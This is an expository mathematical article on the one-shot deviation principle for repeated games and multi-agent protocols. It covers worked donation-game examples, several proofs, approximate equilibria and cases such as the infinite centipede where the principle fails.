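# One-Shot Deviation Checks for Equilibrium in Repeated Multi-Agent Protocols

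## Protocols as strategies in a repeated game

The one-shot deviation principle is a game theory result about interactions that go on for many rounds. It is used to check whether a set of rules of behaviour, one for each participant, is stable, meaning that nobody ever gains by breaking their own rule. A participant can break a rule in endlessly many ways, such as once, in every third round, or only after someone else has done something unusual. Under the principle, it is enough to check single departures after which the participant goes back to the rule. Economists rely on it throughout the theory of repeated games, and computer scientists apply it to protocols for networks whose machines have owners with their own interests.

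### The donation game, round after round

In a repeated game, the same agents play a *stage game* once in every round. A stage game consists of the agents, the actions available to each of them, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The running example is the donation game, in which two agents, Ann and Bob, simultaneously each decide whether to help the other. Helping reduces the helper's payoff by c = 1 and raises the other agent's payoff by b = 3. The table lists Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

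| | Bob helps | Bob withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ann withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) describes the donation game as a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Bob does, Ann gains exactly 1 by withholding help, because she saves the cost of helping, and the same is true for Bob. In a single round, both therefore withhold and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get from mutual help. Repetition can change this, because Bob's help in later rounds can depend on what Ann does in this one.

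Rounds are numbered from 0. A *history* is the record of play up to the start of a round. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, writes it as hᵗ = (a⁰, …, aᵗ⁻¹), where each entry lists what every agent did in one past round. At the start of round 0 the history is empty. The donation game has four possible outcomes per round, so there are 4ᵗ possible histories at the start of round t.

A *protocol* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to an agent after every history. A protocol that never randomises is *pure*. A *profile* consists of one protocol for each agent. Game theorists usually call a protocol a "strategy". *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) explains why the two terms are equivalent, using a network in which agents must agree on a common value. In each synchronous round, every agent sends messages, receives messages and updates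 its variables. An agent's history consists of the value it initially preferred and, for each round, the messages it sent and received and its decision, if it has made one. A protocol in distributed computing maps each such history to a distribution over the agent's next actions. A strategy in game theory maps each information set, meaning a set of situations the agent cannot tell apart, to such a distribution. The two functions coincide because an agent's own history determines which situations it can tell apart. In the donation game, Ann and Bob both see every past action, so they share one history.

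A strategy has to be complete, so it must cover histories that would never occur if everyone followed the profile, including those in which the agent has already broken its own rule. Suppose Ann can use one of two protocols. Under the first, she always helps. Under the second, she helps until someone withholds, and then withholds forever. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, calls the second the Grim Strategy and points out that an agent who follows it keeps withholding even if it was the first to do so. If Ann and Bob both use the first protocol, or both use the second, an observer sees them help in every round. The protocols differ only in what happens after someone withholds, and that difference determines whether Bob has any reason to help.

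### Payoffs over time

To compare protocols, each agent needs a single number for an infinite stream of payoffs. The usual choice is the *normalised discounted payoff*

(1 − δ)(u⁰ + δu¹ + δ²u² + …),

where uᵗ is the agent's payoff in round t and the *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. If protocols randomise, the formula takes expected payoffs. The factor 1 − δ puts the repeated game on the same scale as the stage game, as Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, notes: an agent who receives 2 in every round has a payoff of 2.

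The timing of payoffs matters as well as their total. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns helping, with Bob helping in round 0, Ann in round 1, and so on. Ann receives 3, −1, 3, −1, …, and Bob receives −1, 3, −1, 3, …. Each averages 1 per round in the long run. But with δ = 0.9, Ann's payoff is about 1.11 and Bob's is about 0.89, because Ann gets her good round first.

Ali interprets δ either as a measure of patience or as the probability that the interaction continues for another round, in which case δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. Rasmusen stresses that a constant chance of stopping differs from a known end. If both agents in a prisoner's dilemma can foresee the last round, they defect in it, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With a constant chance of stopping, there is no known last round from which to start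 this argument.

The *continuation payoff* after a history h is the same discounted sum, counted from h onwards as if h were the start. Write it U(σ | h) for an agent when everyone follows the profile σ. For pure protocols it satisfies

U(σ | h) = (1 − δ)u(a) + δU(σ | ha),

where a is the combination of actions that σ prescribes at h, and ha is the history h with a added at the end. Today's payoff gets weight 1 − δ and everything after it gets weight δ. The equation is so simple because the game that remains after any history, the *continuation game*, has the same structure as the whole.

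### Equilibrium and threats that nobody would carry out

A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can raise its payoff by switching to another protocol while the others keep theirs. That is, Uᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative protocol σ′ᵢ, where σ₋ᵢ denotes the protocols of all agents except i. These payoffs are measured from the start of play. The actions a profile prescribes after histories it never reaches therefore matter only as a deterrent to switching, and the definition does not require that agents would want to take those actions if such a history occurred.

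Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, illustrates the problem using a car park whose single entrance is too narrow for two cars. A sensible protocol might give priority to cars that are leaving and let cars alternate when there are queues on both sides. Suppose the protocol also has a penalty, so that if any car goes out of turn, all the other cars stop permanently. This is a Nash equilibrium, since no driver gains by jumping the queue if everyone else then stops. But the drivers who would have to enforce the penalty also want to get home. Once a car has jumped the queue, they would do better to drive on, and an impatient driver who foresees this has no reason to wait. Game theorists call such a threat *non-credible*. Halpern and Vilaça face the same problem in their consensus protocol, which deters cheating with the threat that the agents will reach no agreement, the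 outcome every agent likes least. They address it with a stronger equilibrium notion that also accounts for agents' beliefs about past play.

A non-credible threat is easy to build in the donation game too. Suppose Ann and Bob help each other until one of them withholds while the other helps. From then on, the offender must help in every round and the other withholds in every round. With δ = 0.9, helping forever is worth 2 to each agent from the start of play. If Ann withholds in round 0, she gets 3 once and Bob never helps again, so the best she can reach is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3. Neither agent can gain by changing protocol alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. But if Ann does withhold, the protocol requires her to help in every later round and get nothing back, for a continuation payoff of −1. She could get 0 by not helping, so the threat is not credible.

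*Subgame perfect equilibrium*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such profiles. A profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium of the continuation game after every history, including histories the agents would never reach by following it. The penance profile fails after Ann's offence, and the car park profile fails after the first person jumps the queue. The Grim Strategy does not have this defect, because once somebody has withheld, each agent expects the other to withhold forever, and neither can do better than to withhold too.

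### One-shot, finite and infinite deviations

Subgame perfection requires comparing an agent's protocol with every alternative after every history. Any other protocol for the same agent is a *deviation*. Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, classifies deviations by the set of histories at which the agent's choice changes. A deviation is *finite* if this set is finite and *infinite* otherwise. A *one-shot deviation* changes the agent's choice at no more than one history. Ali's definition requires exactly one, which excludes the trivial case where nothing changes.

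A deviation is one-shot if it differs from the protocol at only one history, which is stricter than differing in only one round. Suppose Ann's protocol is to always help, and her alternative is to withhold in round 5 regardless of what happened before. Any single run of the game contains only one departure. But round 5 can begin after any of 4⁵ = 1,024 histories, and the alternative differs from the protocol at all of them, so it is a finite deviation but not a one-shot one.

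A second mistake concerns the return to the protocol. After a one-shot deviation, the agent does what the protocol prescribes for the *new* history, which includes the deviation. Suppose both agents use the Grim Strategy and Ann deviates once, in round 0. Returning to the protocol means that she withholds from then on, because somebody has withheld. Her payoffs are 3, 0, 0, …, worth 0.3 at δ = 0.9. If she instead withholds in round 0 and helps in every later round, her payoffs are 3, −1, −1, …, worth −0.6. This is an infinite deviation, even though it looks like a single lapse, because the Grim Strategy prescribes withholding at every later history.

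The gain from a one-shot deviation is measured from the history where it occurs. Ali emphasises this because a deviation at a history that the profile never reaches does not change payoffs at the start of play. A Nash equilibrium can therefore contain profitable one-shot deviations, but only at histories that do not arise when everyone complies.

The penance profile has a profitable one-shot deviation. If Ann has just withheld and Bob has helped, her payoff from following the protocol is −1. If she skips the penance in the next round only and then takes it up, her payoff is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, a gain of 0.1. Skipping two rounds gains 0.19, skipping ten gains about 0.65, and skipping all of them, an infinite deviation, gains 1. The one-round deviation is enough to show that the profile is not subgame perfect.

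It is useful to know whether a protocol with any profitable deviation always has a profitable one-shot deviation, because there are too many alternative protocols to check individually. In the donation game, an agent chooses between two actions at every history, so a game with N histories has 2ᴺ pure protocols per agent.

| Rounds | Histories at which an agent acts | Pure protocols for one agent | Pure plans that depend only on the other agent's moves |
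|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | about 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁰² | 2,147,483,648 |

Rasmusen, citing the economist Robert Sugden, puts the number of strategies in a five-round prisoner's dilemma at over two billion, which matches the last column. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality*, drawing on the same pages of Sugden, also describes strategies that respond to opponents' past actions. The smaller count is enough to compare protocols from the start of play, because an agent with a pure plan can work out its own past moves from the plan. Subgame perfection requires the larger count, because a protocol must also cover histories in which the agent has broken it. If the game has no last round, there are uncountably many pure protocols.

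The one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check every alternative strategy. When agents discount future payoffs, a strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no agent has a profitable one-shot deviation after any history. In the five-round game, this means 341 comparisons for each agent, one per history. Work on protocols relies heavily on this result. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), which studies the use of staked deposits to keep providers of machine-learning computation honest, verifies all of its equilibria solely by ruling out profitable one-shot deviations.

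One direction of the principle follows from the definition, because a subgame perfect profile has no profitable deviations, one-shot or otherwise. The converse, that a profile with no profitable one-shot deviations is subgame perfect, needs a proof, which uses discounting to handle infinite deviations. In the games on graphs that Brice studies, a profile that withstands every one-shot deviation after every history also withstands every finite deviation, whatever the payoffs. But for some ways of adding up payoffs over time, an agent can gain by deviating forever even though no finite number of deviations is profitable.

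## The one-shot deviation theorem and its proofs

Discounting prevents this failure. When distant payoffs count for little, an agent that gains by deviating forever also gains by deviating for a limited time, and then at least one single departure must be profitable too. To state this exactly, fix a profile σ. Suppose that after a history h agent i takes an action aᵢ while the others follow σ, and that everybody follows σ from the next round on. Agent i's *one-shot gain* is

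gᵢ(h, aᵢ) = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δUᵢ(σ | ha) − Uᵢ(σ | h),

where a combines aᵢ with the actions that σ prescribes for the others at h. If the others randomise, the formula takes expected values. The theorem applies when every agent observes all past actions, stage payoffs lie between fixed bounds, and δ is below 1:

> A profile σ is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if gᵢ(h, aᵢ) ≤ 0 for every agent i, every history h and every action aᵢ.

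The condition is stated only for single actions, but a deviating agent may also randomise. The gain from a random deviation is an average of the gains from the actions in it, so it cannot be positive if none of those gains is positive. If σ itself randomises at h, the gains from the actions it uses there average to zero, because following σ gains nothing relative to σ. If none of these gains is positive, each must be zero, so the agent is indifferent between all the actions it mixes.

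Dall'Ara's *Repeated Games with Observable Actions* separates two versions of the theorem. If the game has a last round, the theorem needs no condition on how payoffs accumulate. Without a last round, payoffs must be *continuous at infinity*, meaning that two courses of play that agree for long enough have almost the same payoff. Bounded stage payoffs and discounting together guarantee this.

### One agent's decision problem

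The theorem comes from dynamic programming, the study of how a single decision-maker should act when each choice affects later ones. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits it to the statistician David Blackwell, who formulated it in a 1965 paper on discounted dynamic programming. The theorem also applies to games because, once the other agents' protocols are fixed, the remaining agent has an ordinary decision problem.

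Suppose Bob uses the Grim Strategy in the donation game. His rule is fixed even though his actions depend on Ann's, so Ann can treat him as part of her environment, with each history as a state. If nobody has withheld so far, helping earns her 2 and leads to another history of the same kind, while withholding earns her 3 and leads to a history after which Bob never helps. Subgame perfection requires that Ann's protocol be optimal from every history onwards given Bob's rule, and that Bob's be optimal from every history onwards given Ann's.

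Blackwell had the central idea before 1965. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, cites a 1962 paper by Blackwell for the theorem that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, a policy is optimal if making one different decision before starting it is never an improvement. The proof compares the policy with any alternative sequence of decisions. Making the alternative's second decision and then starting the policy is no better than starting the policy at once, and this remains true when the alternative's first decision precedes both. Repeating this step shows that the first n decisions of the alternative, followed by the policy, are never better than the policy alone. As n grows, the value of this combination approaches the value of the alternative, because the discount factor shrinks everything after round n, so the alternative is no better than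 the policy either.

The result therefore does not depend on the other agents being in equilibrium, or even on the agent being right about them. In *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026), a player has a conjecture, which assigns probabilities to the other players' actions after every history. Given this conjecture, a strategy is *one-step optimal* if changing the action at a single history never improves it, and *sequentially optimal* if no other strategy does better from any history. Battigalli shows that in finite games the two properties are equivalent to each other and to planning backwards, which means finding the best action at the last decisions, taking the resulting values as given, and moving one stage earlier. Equilibrium also requires each agent's conjecture to match what the others' protocols prescribe. If Ann is wrong about Bob, a one-shot check still establishes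 that her plan is best, but only against the behaviour she expects.

When every agent has finitely many actions, the histories can be listed one by one and the decision problem raises no technical difficulty. A continuum of actions or states can create one. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) gives an example in which the payoff function is measurable, so expected payoffs are defined, but the best payoff available in each state is not a measurable function of the state. The standard equations for optimal values then fail, and Light's version of the theory has to assume that such cases do not arise.

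### Undoing the last departure

Only one direction of the theorem is nontrivial. Suppose some protocol does better for Ann than σ after some history h. We must then find a profitable one-shot deviation, possibly at a different history.

For a finite deviation, LSE's *Repeated Games* lecture notes work backwards from the last departure. They pick a history k where Ann departs from σ and after which she never departs again. From k onwards, her alternative is a one-shot deviation because it differs from σ only at k. The notes then restore the prescribed action at k.

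If restoring σ's action at k lowers her continuation payoff there, the departure at k was a profitable one-shot deviation. Otherwise, restoring the action does not lower her payoff from h either, because that payoff depends on what happens at k only through the continuation payoff at k, multiplied by the probability of reaching k and by a power of δ, and neither factor is negative. Ann now has a profitable alternative with one departure fewer, and she can repeat the procedure. The procedure must end with a profitable one-shot deviation, because otherwise she would undo every departure and be left with σ, which cannot do better than σ.

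To illustrate the procedure, suppose Ann and Bob both use the Grim Strategy with δ = 0.2, which makes them too impatient for it to be an equilibrium. Complying is worth 2 to each. Suppose Ann withholds in round 0, helps in round 1, and then returns to the protocol. Bob withholds from round 1 on, so her payoffs are 3, −1, 0, 0, …, worth 0.8 × (3 − 0.2) = 2.24. She gains 0.24 by departing twice. Her last departure is helping in round 1, when the Grim Strategy prescribes withholding. Undoing it raises her payoff to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and leaves a single departure, in round 0, with a gain of 0.4.

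If an agent profits from a plan that accepts a loss now to reach a position where it can gain later, the later step is profitable on its own, as a one-shot deviation at the history where the agent takes it. The check finds that step only if it covers every history, including those an agent reaches by breaking its own protocol.

The proof uses one property of payoffs, which Ray calls consistency. If one course of play is at least as good as another overall, it is also at least as good when counted from the point where they diverge. Discounted sums have this property because the two courses give the same payoffs before that point.

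### Cutting off an infinite deviation

An infinite deviation may have no last departure, so there may be nowhere to begin undoing. Suppose such a deviation gains Ann an amount G after h. Let her follow it for T rounds and then return to σ. For those T rounds nothing changes. After that, her payoff in any round changes by at most R, the difference between the highest and lowest stage payoffs. Returning early therefore costs her at most

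(1 − δ)(δᵀR + δᵀ⁺¹R + δᵀ⁺²R + …) = δᵀR.

If T is large enough that δᵀR < G, the shortened deviation is still profitable. If agents have finitely many actions, only finitely many histories can arise within T rounds, so the shortened deviation contains finitely many departures and Ann can undo them one at a time. With infinitely many actions, she can instead work backward round by round, undoing all the departures in the last round together.

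In the donation game, stage payoffs run from −1 to 3, so R = 4. Take δ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, meaning that returning early may cost at most 0.1. Then T must satisfy 4 × 0.9ᵀ ≤ 0.1. At T = 35 the left side is 0.1001, which just misses, and at T = 36 it is 0.0901. So if Ann has any deviation that gains more than 0.1, she still gains if she abandons it after 36 rounds. More patient agents need a later cut-off:

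| Discount factor δ | Rounds needed for a payoff range of 4 and a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 368 |

The LSE lecture notes bound the loss from returning by using the best one-period payoff instead of the range of payoffs. This works when normalised payoffs are never negative. In the donation game it would give a cut-off of 33 rounds, at which the true loss could still be 0.12, because Ann may give up payoffs of 3 and receive −1 instead.

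The cut-off serves only to prove the theorem. Once the theorem is established, nobody has to choose a T at all.

Neither half of the argument requires the stage game to be the same in every round. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, proves the theorem for games in which the available actions depend on history. Ray's examples include an oil cartel whose members can extract only what is left in the ground and a contract that ends as soon as the agent breaks it. The argument does require that the distant future have little effect on payoffs, since otherwise there may be no finite T that is long enough.

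### A proof by telescoping

A different proof handles finite and infinite deviations together and also measures how much a deviation gains. Let Ann follow any alternative σ′ from a history h onwards, while the others follow σ. Count rounds from h as 0, 1, 2, and so on. Write uₜ for her stage payoff in round t, and Vₜ for the continuation payoff she would have if she returned to σ at the start of that round. Her one-shot gain from what she does in round t is gₜ = (1 − δ)uₜ + δVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. Weighting each gain by its discount factor gives

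g₀ = (1 − δ)u₀ + δV₁ − V₀

δg₁ = (1 − δ)δu₁ + δ²V₂ − δV₁

δ²g₂ = (1 − δ)δ²u₂ + δ³V₃ − δ²V₂

and so on. When these lines are added, +δV₁ cancels −δV₁, +δ²V₂ cancels −δ²V₂, and the sum collapses like a telescope. After T rounds, all that remains is Ann's discounted payoff from those rounds, plus δᵀV_T, minus V₀. As T grows, δᵀV_T vanishes, because continuation payoffs are bounded. The discounted payoffs add up to U(σ′ | h), and V₀ is U(σ | h). Taking expectations over any randomness,

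U(σ′ | h) − U(σ | h) = E[g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …].

The total gain from any deviation equals the expected discounted sum of the one-shot gains along the deviator's path. If no one-shot gain is positive, the total cannot be positive, which proves the theorem. The proof needs discounting only to make δᵀV_T vanish as T grows.

Ann's two departures at δ = 0.2 illustrate the identity. Withholding in round 0 has a one-shot gain of 0.4. Helping in round 1 lowers her payoff, measured from that round, by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and has no later effect, so g₁ = −0.8. From round 2 she complies and gains nothing. The total gain is 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, as before.

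Researchers in reinforcement learning know this identity as the *performance difference lemma*. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it to compare two policies, and they call the one-shot gain the "advantage" of an action. They normalise payoffs by 1 − δ, as game theorists do. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, derives the same formula for unnormalised discounted sums. The scaling does not affect the identity because it multiplies both sides equally. Sun also gives the form for a fixed number of rounds without discounting, in which the total gain is the sum of the expected one-shot gains.

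The gains in the identity measure departures from σ, but they are averaged over histories that arise under σ′. Kakade and Langford warn that this mismatch can hide large improvements. Even if the best available one-shot gain averages less than ε along the path of the current policy, an optimal policy may do much better, because it may spend its time in states that the current policy seldom visits. Their bound on the shortfall is ε/(1 − δ) multiplied by the largest ratio, across states, of the optimal policy's discounted visit frequency to the current policy's. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a chain by choosing at random among three actions, of which two lead left and one leads right. With a chain length of 50, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal at the right-hand end, so data from its ordinary behaviour would contain no evidence that the goal was worth reaching.

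For a protocol in a game, the ratio is infinite whenever a deviation leads to a history that never occurs under compliance, so even extensive records of compliant play are not enough to bound what an agent could gain by deviating. We can bound that gain by bounding the one-shot gain at every history.

### When one-shot gains are small but positive

In practice an agent may have a small incentive to depart. A designer may have estimated its costs imperfectly, or may tolerate minor temptations to keep a protocol simple. Suppose that every one-shot gain is at most ε. By the identity, no deviation can gain more than

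ε + δε + δ²ε + … = ε/(1 − δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.95, the limit is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which is twenty times the largest one-shot gain. With δ = 0.99, the limit is 1, which is a hundred times that gain.

This multiplication seems less severe when gains are expressed as payoffs per round. At δ = 0.95, normalisation gives a single round's payoff a weight of 0.05, so a one-shot gain of 0.01 equals an extra 0.2 in one round. A total gain of 0.2 equals an extra 0.2 in every round. The bound therefore means that if no one-shot deviation is worth more than an extra 0.2 in one round, no deviation is worth more than an extra 0.2 in every round.

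No smaller bound holds in general. Change the donation game so that helping costs 0.2 instead of 1, and let both agents follow the protocol "always help". Bob never reacts when Ann withholds, so she saves 0.2 each time. With δ = 0.95, her one-shot gain is ε = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 at every history. If she withholds forever, she gains 0.2 in every round, which equals ε/(1 − δ). The same construction works for any ε and δ if helping costs ε/(1 − δ).

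The bound is too high when an agent cannot repeat its gain indefinitely. If the agent can gain at most 0.01 in each of ten rounds, for example because the others exclude it afterwards, its total gain is at most 0.01 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/0.05, or about 0.08. The bound is also uninformative when ε is large relative to 1 − δ. In the donation game, no deviation can gain more than 4 under any protocol, so at δ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.04.

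Light proves a closely related result for single-agent problems. If a policy's action in every state comes within ε(1 − δ) of the best possible value, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, then the whole policy comes within ε of the optimum. This differs slightly from a one-shot deviation, after which the agent returns to its own protocol, whether or not that protocol is optimal. But small errors accumulate in the same way, and the factor is again 1/(1 − δ). A designer can use either result to set a target for one-shot gains. To keep every total gain below 0.01 at δ = 0.95, it is enough to keep every one-shot gain below 0.0005.

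### Gains measured at the time of deviation

Economists' definitions of approximate equilibrium differ in when they measure an agent's gain from deviating. Radner (1980) required that no agent gain more than ε by deviating after any history, but valued that gain from the start of play. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002; journal version 2005) measures it from the history where the deviation begins. The paper calls Radner's notion *ex ante* and its own *contemporaneous*. The contemporaneous requirement is stricter, because discounting can make a large gain in the distant future negligible when valued from the start of play.

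They illustrate the difference with a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs as the donation game. Both agents use the Grim Strategy. If they are patient enough, the only profitable deviation is to withhold in the last round, which gains 1 at that moment. With δ = 0.95 and 91 rounds, that gain is worth 0.95⁹⁰, slightly less than 0.01, at the start of play. The profile is therefore an ex ante equilibrium for ε = 0.01, but it is not a contemporaneous equilibrium for any ε below 1. For ε below 1, the only contemporaneous equilibrium in pure protocols is for both agents to always withhold, because they must withhold in the last round and therefore, by backward induction, in every earlier round.

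In this example the ex ante profile survives because the game is long relative to ε. Mailath and colleagues prove that in any given finite game, if ε is small enough, the pure profiles that satisfy either definition are exactly the pure subgame perfect equilibria. In infinite games the definitions can differ for every positive ε. In their example, either agent can take a surplus at any time, and the surplus grows as fast as the agents discount it. If both plan to take it in some late round, they have to split it and pay a cost. One of them could take half of it alone a round earlier, for a gain of δ/2 at that moment. Measured from the start of play, this gain approaches zero as the planned round gets later.

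The bound from the previous proof holds from every history onwards, so it applies to contemporaneous gains. If all one-shot gains are at most ε, the profile is a contemporaneous perfect equilibrium with tolerance ε/(1 − δ).

Mailath and colleagues study such profiles because an analyst who knows payoffs only approximately might miss equilibria of the real game by looking only for exact equilibria of the model. They show that every pure contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium is an exact subgame perfect equilibrium of a nearby game, in which the reward in each round differs from the original by at most ε/2. The proof relies on the one-shot theorem. Working backwards from long histories, they raise the reward for each prescribed action just enough to remove any profitable one-shot deviation, and discounting then ensures that no other deviation is profitable.

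The 2002 paper also states the reverse, that an exact equilibrium of a game within this distance is a contemporaneous ε-equilibrium of the original. With plain discounted sums, a bound of ε is too small. Suppose a single agent chooses in every round between a reward of 0 and a reward of ε. In a nearby game where both choices pay ε/2, always choosing the first is optimal. In the original game, switching to the other choice forever gains ε/(1 − δ). The claim holds if continuation payoffs, rather than single-round rewards, differ by at most ε/2. In the abstract of their revised version, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) drop the constant and refer to "a perturbed game with nearly the same payoffs".

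## Payoffs for which the theorem fails

Both proofs use discounting to handle deviations that never end, but a weaker property, *continuity at infinity*, is enough. It dates from a 1983 article reprinted as Fudenberg and Levine (2008), *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*. A game is continuous at infinity if, for every ε > 0, there is a number K such that any two courses of play that are identical for the first K rounds give each agent payoffs less than ε apart. For the donation game with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the 36-round cut-off is such a K.

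To see where the proof needs this condition, take a pure profile σ that passes every one-shot check, and let σ′ be any alternative protocol for Ann. Let W_T be her payoff from following σ′ for T rounds and then returning to σ, so W₀ is her payoff from complying. Whatever the payoffs are, we can show that no W_T exceeds W₀ by undoing her departures one at a time.

But if σ′ never returns to σ, its payoff is not among the W_T. Continuity at infinity ensures that σ′ and its truncated version yield almost the same payoff when T is large, because they coincide for T rounds. Without such a condition, σ′ may yield more than W₀ even though none of its truncations does.

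### Acting infinitely often

Ray gives an example with one agent, who chooses a or b in every round. The agent earns a total payoff of 1 if it chooses a infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Suppose its protocol is to choose b after every history. After any history, even one that already contains many a's, choosing a once and then returning to b earns 0, the same as complying. Choosing a in a million rounds and b in the rest also earns 0, but always choosing a earns 1.

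Here W_T = 0 for every T, while σ′ yields a payoff of 1. Continuity at infinity fails because two courses of play can be identical for any number of rounds and still differ in payoff by 1.

Ray calls the example "rather silly, but perfectly legitimate". Computer scientists use payoffs of the same form, called Büchi objectives, to specify systems that must keep doing something forever. If a server's payoff is 1 for answering infinitely many requests and 0 otherwise, the protocol "never answer" passes every one-shot check.

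### Long-run averages

Suppose that Ann and Bob both follow "always help" in the donation game and care only about their long-run average payoff per round. Bob helps whatever Ann does. If she complies, she averages 2. If she withholds once, she receives 3 in that round and 2 in all the others, so her average over n rounds is 2 + 1/n, which approaches 2. A single round has no weight in the long-run average, so her one-shot gain is 0 after every history. But if she never helps, she averages 3, so the profile is not even a Nash equilibrium, although it passes every one-shot check.

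With discounting, the check detects the problem for any δ below 1, although the one-shot gain shrinks as agents become more patient:

| How Ann values the future | Gain from withholding once | Gain from never helping |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| δ = 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 1 |

The factor 1/(1 − δ) in the bound on total gains grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Under long-run average payoffs, no multiple of the one-shot gain bounds the total gain.

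The Grim Strategy also passes the check under long-run averages, and it really is subgame perfect. If Ann withholds even once, Bob never helps again, and her average falls from 2 to at most 0. Anyone who uses long-run averages therefore needs a separate argument to tell the two profiles apart.

### The infinite centipede

The check can fail even when every one-shot deviation causes a strict loss, unlike in the two examples so far, where a finite deviation leaves the agent exactly as well off as before. *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) gives an example. Two players, here called Ann and Bob, take turns deciding whether to stop a game or continue. Ann decides at stages 1, 3, 5, … and Bob at stages 2, 4, 6, …. If one of them stops at stage w, both receive (−1)ʷ/w, which is negative at Ann's stages and positive at Bob's. If nobody ever stops,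 both receive 1.

Suppose Ann always continues and Bob always stops, so the game ends at stage 2 and pays 1/2 to each. At any of her stages w, Ann would get −1/w by stopping, while continuing gets her 1/(w + 1) when Bob stops at the next stage. At any of his stages w, Bob gets 1/w by stopping. If he continues once and then returns to his protocol, he gets only 1/(w + 2). Every one-shot deviation strictly lowers the deviator's payoff, and longer finite deviations by Bob are worse still:

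| Times Bob continues before stopping | Stage at which the game ends | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 22 | 1/22 |
| He never stops | None | 1 |

Bob can therefore double his payoff by never stopping, although delaying the stop by any finite number of rounds lowers it. The players have no conflict of interest, since their payoffs are identical.

The result depends on whether the payoff from never stopping exceeds 0, the limit of the payoffs from stopping later and later. If it were 0 or less, the profile would be subgame perfect, because Bob could do no better at stage w than stop and get 1/w. If it were 0.1, Bob would have no profitable deviation at the start, where he gets 1/2, but from stage 12 onwards he would prefer to continue forever.

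### Upward jumps at infinity

In all of these examples, the payoff jumps upwards when a deviation becomes endless. Downward jumps are harmless. Suppose an agent has a cake that it can only eat whole, in a single round, and it gets 1 whenever it eats the cake but 0 if it never does. This payoff is not continuous at infinity, since the agent can postpone eating for any number of rounds and still get 1. The one-shot check still works, since it rejects "never eat", because eating now gains 1, and accepts "eat now", which is optimal.

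Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove a theorem based on this asymmetry. It covers games in which players move one at a time, observe all earlier moves and face no chance events. A player's preferences are *lower semicontinuous* if, whenever a sequence of courses of play converges and none of them is better than some course w, the limit is not better than w either. When all players have such preferences, a pure profile is subgame perfect if and only if no player has a profitable one-shot deviation after any history.

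The proof uses lower semicontinuity in place of the bound on distant payoffs. Suppose an infinite deviation leads to a course of play that is better for the deviator than the one the profile produces. By lower semicontinuity, there is a stage along that course after which every possible continuation is still better than complying. The deviator can return to the protocol at that stage and keep a gain, so some finite deviation is profitable. The earlier argument of undoing the last departure then gives a profitable one-shot deviation.

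The theorem needs only a ranking of outcomes for each player, not numerical payoffs, and it allows infinitely many actions and players. It is more general than the result for continuity at infinity. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that continuity at infinity is equivalent to full continuity under one definition of convergence when players have finitely many options at each move. Their theorem needs only semicontinuity, and it permits other definitions of convergence as long as the set of all courses of play is compact and the set of courses through any given decision point is closed.

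An example shows that whether the theorem applies can depend on how we define distance between courses of play. Two players take turns either fixing a number or passing. The first player may fix a number from 0 up to 1/2, the second a number from 1/2 up to 3/4, the first a number from 3/4 up to 7/8, and so on. If both pass forever, the number is 1. The first player's payoff starts at 0 in each interval and rises towards the interval's upper end, but it is 0 if the final number is 1. The second player is indifferent between all numbers. If we use the usual distance between the final numbers, the payoffs are lower semicontinuous, so the one-shot check is valid. If we treat each course of play as an infinite list of actions and compare the lists entry by entry, the payoffs are not lower semicontinuous and the theorem does not apply.

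Researchers in dynamic programming already knew the single-agent case. In 1975, Sobel assumed a form of *upper* semicontinuity, which excludes downward jumps. Blair showed in 1984 that the one-shot principle needs a form of *lower* semicontinuity instead, and gave an example in which the principle fails without it. The infinite centipede has upper semicontinuous payoffs, which confirms that upper semicontinuity does not help.

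### Players with a last decision

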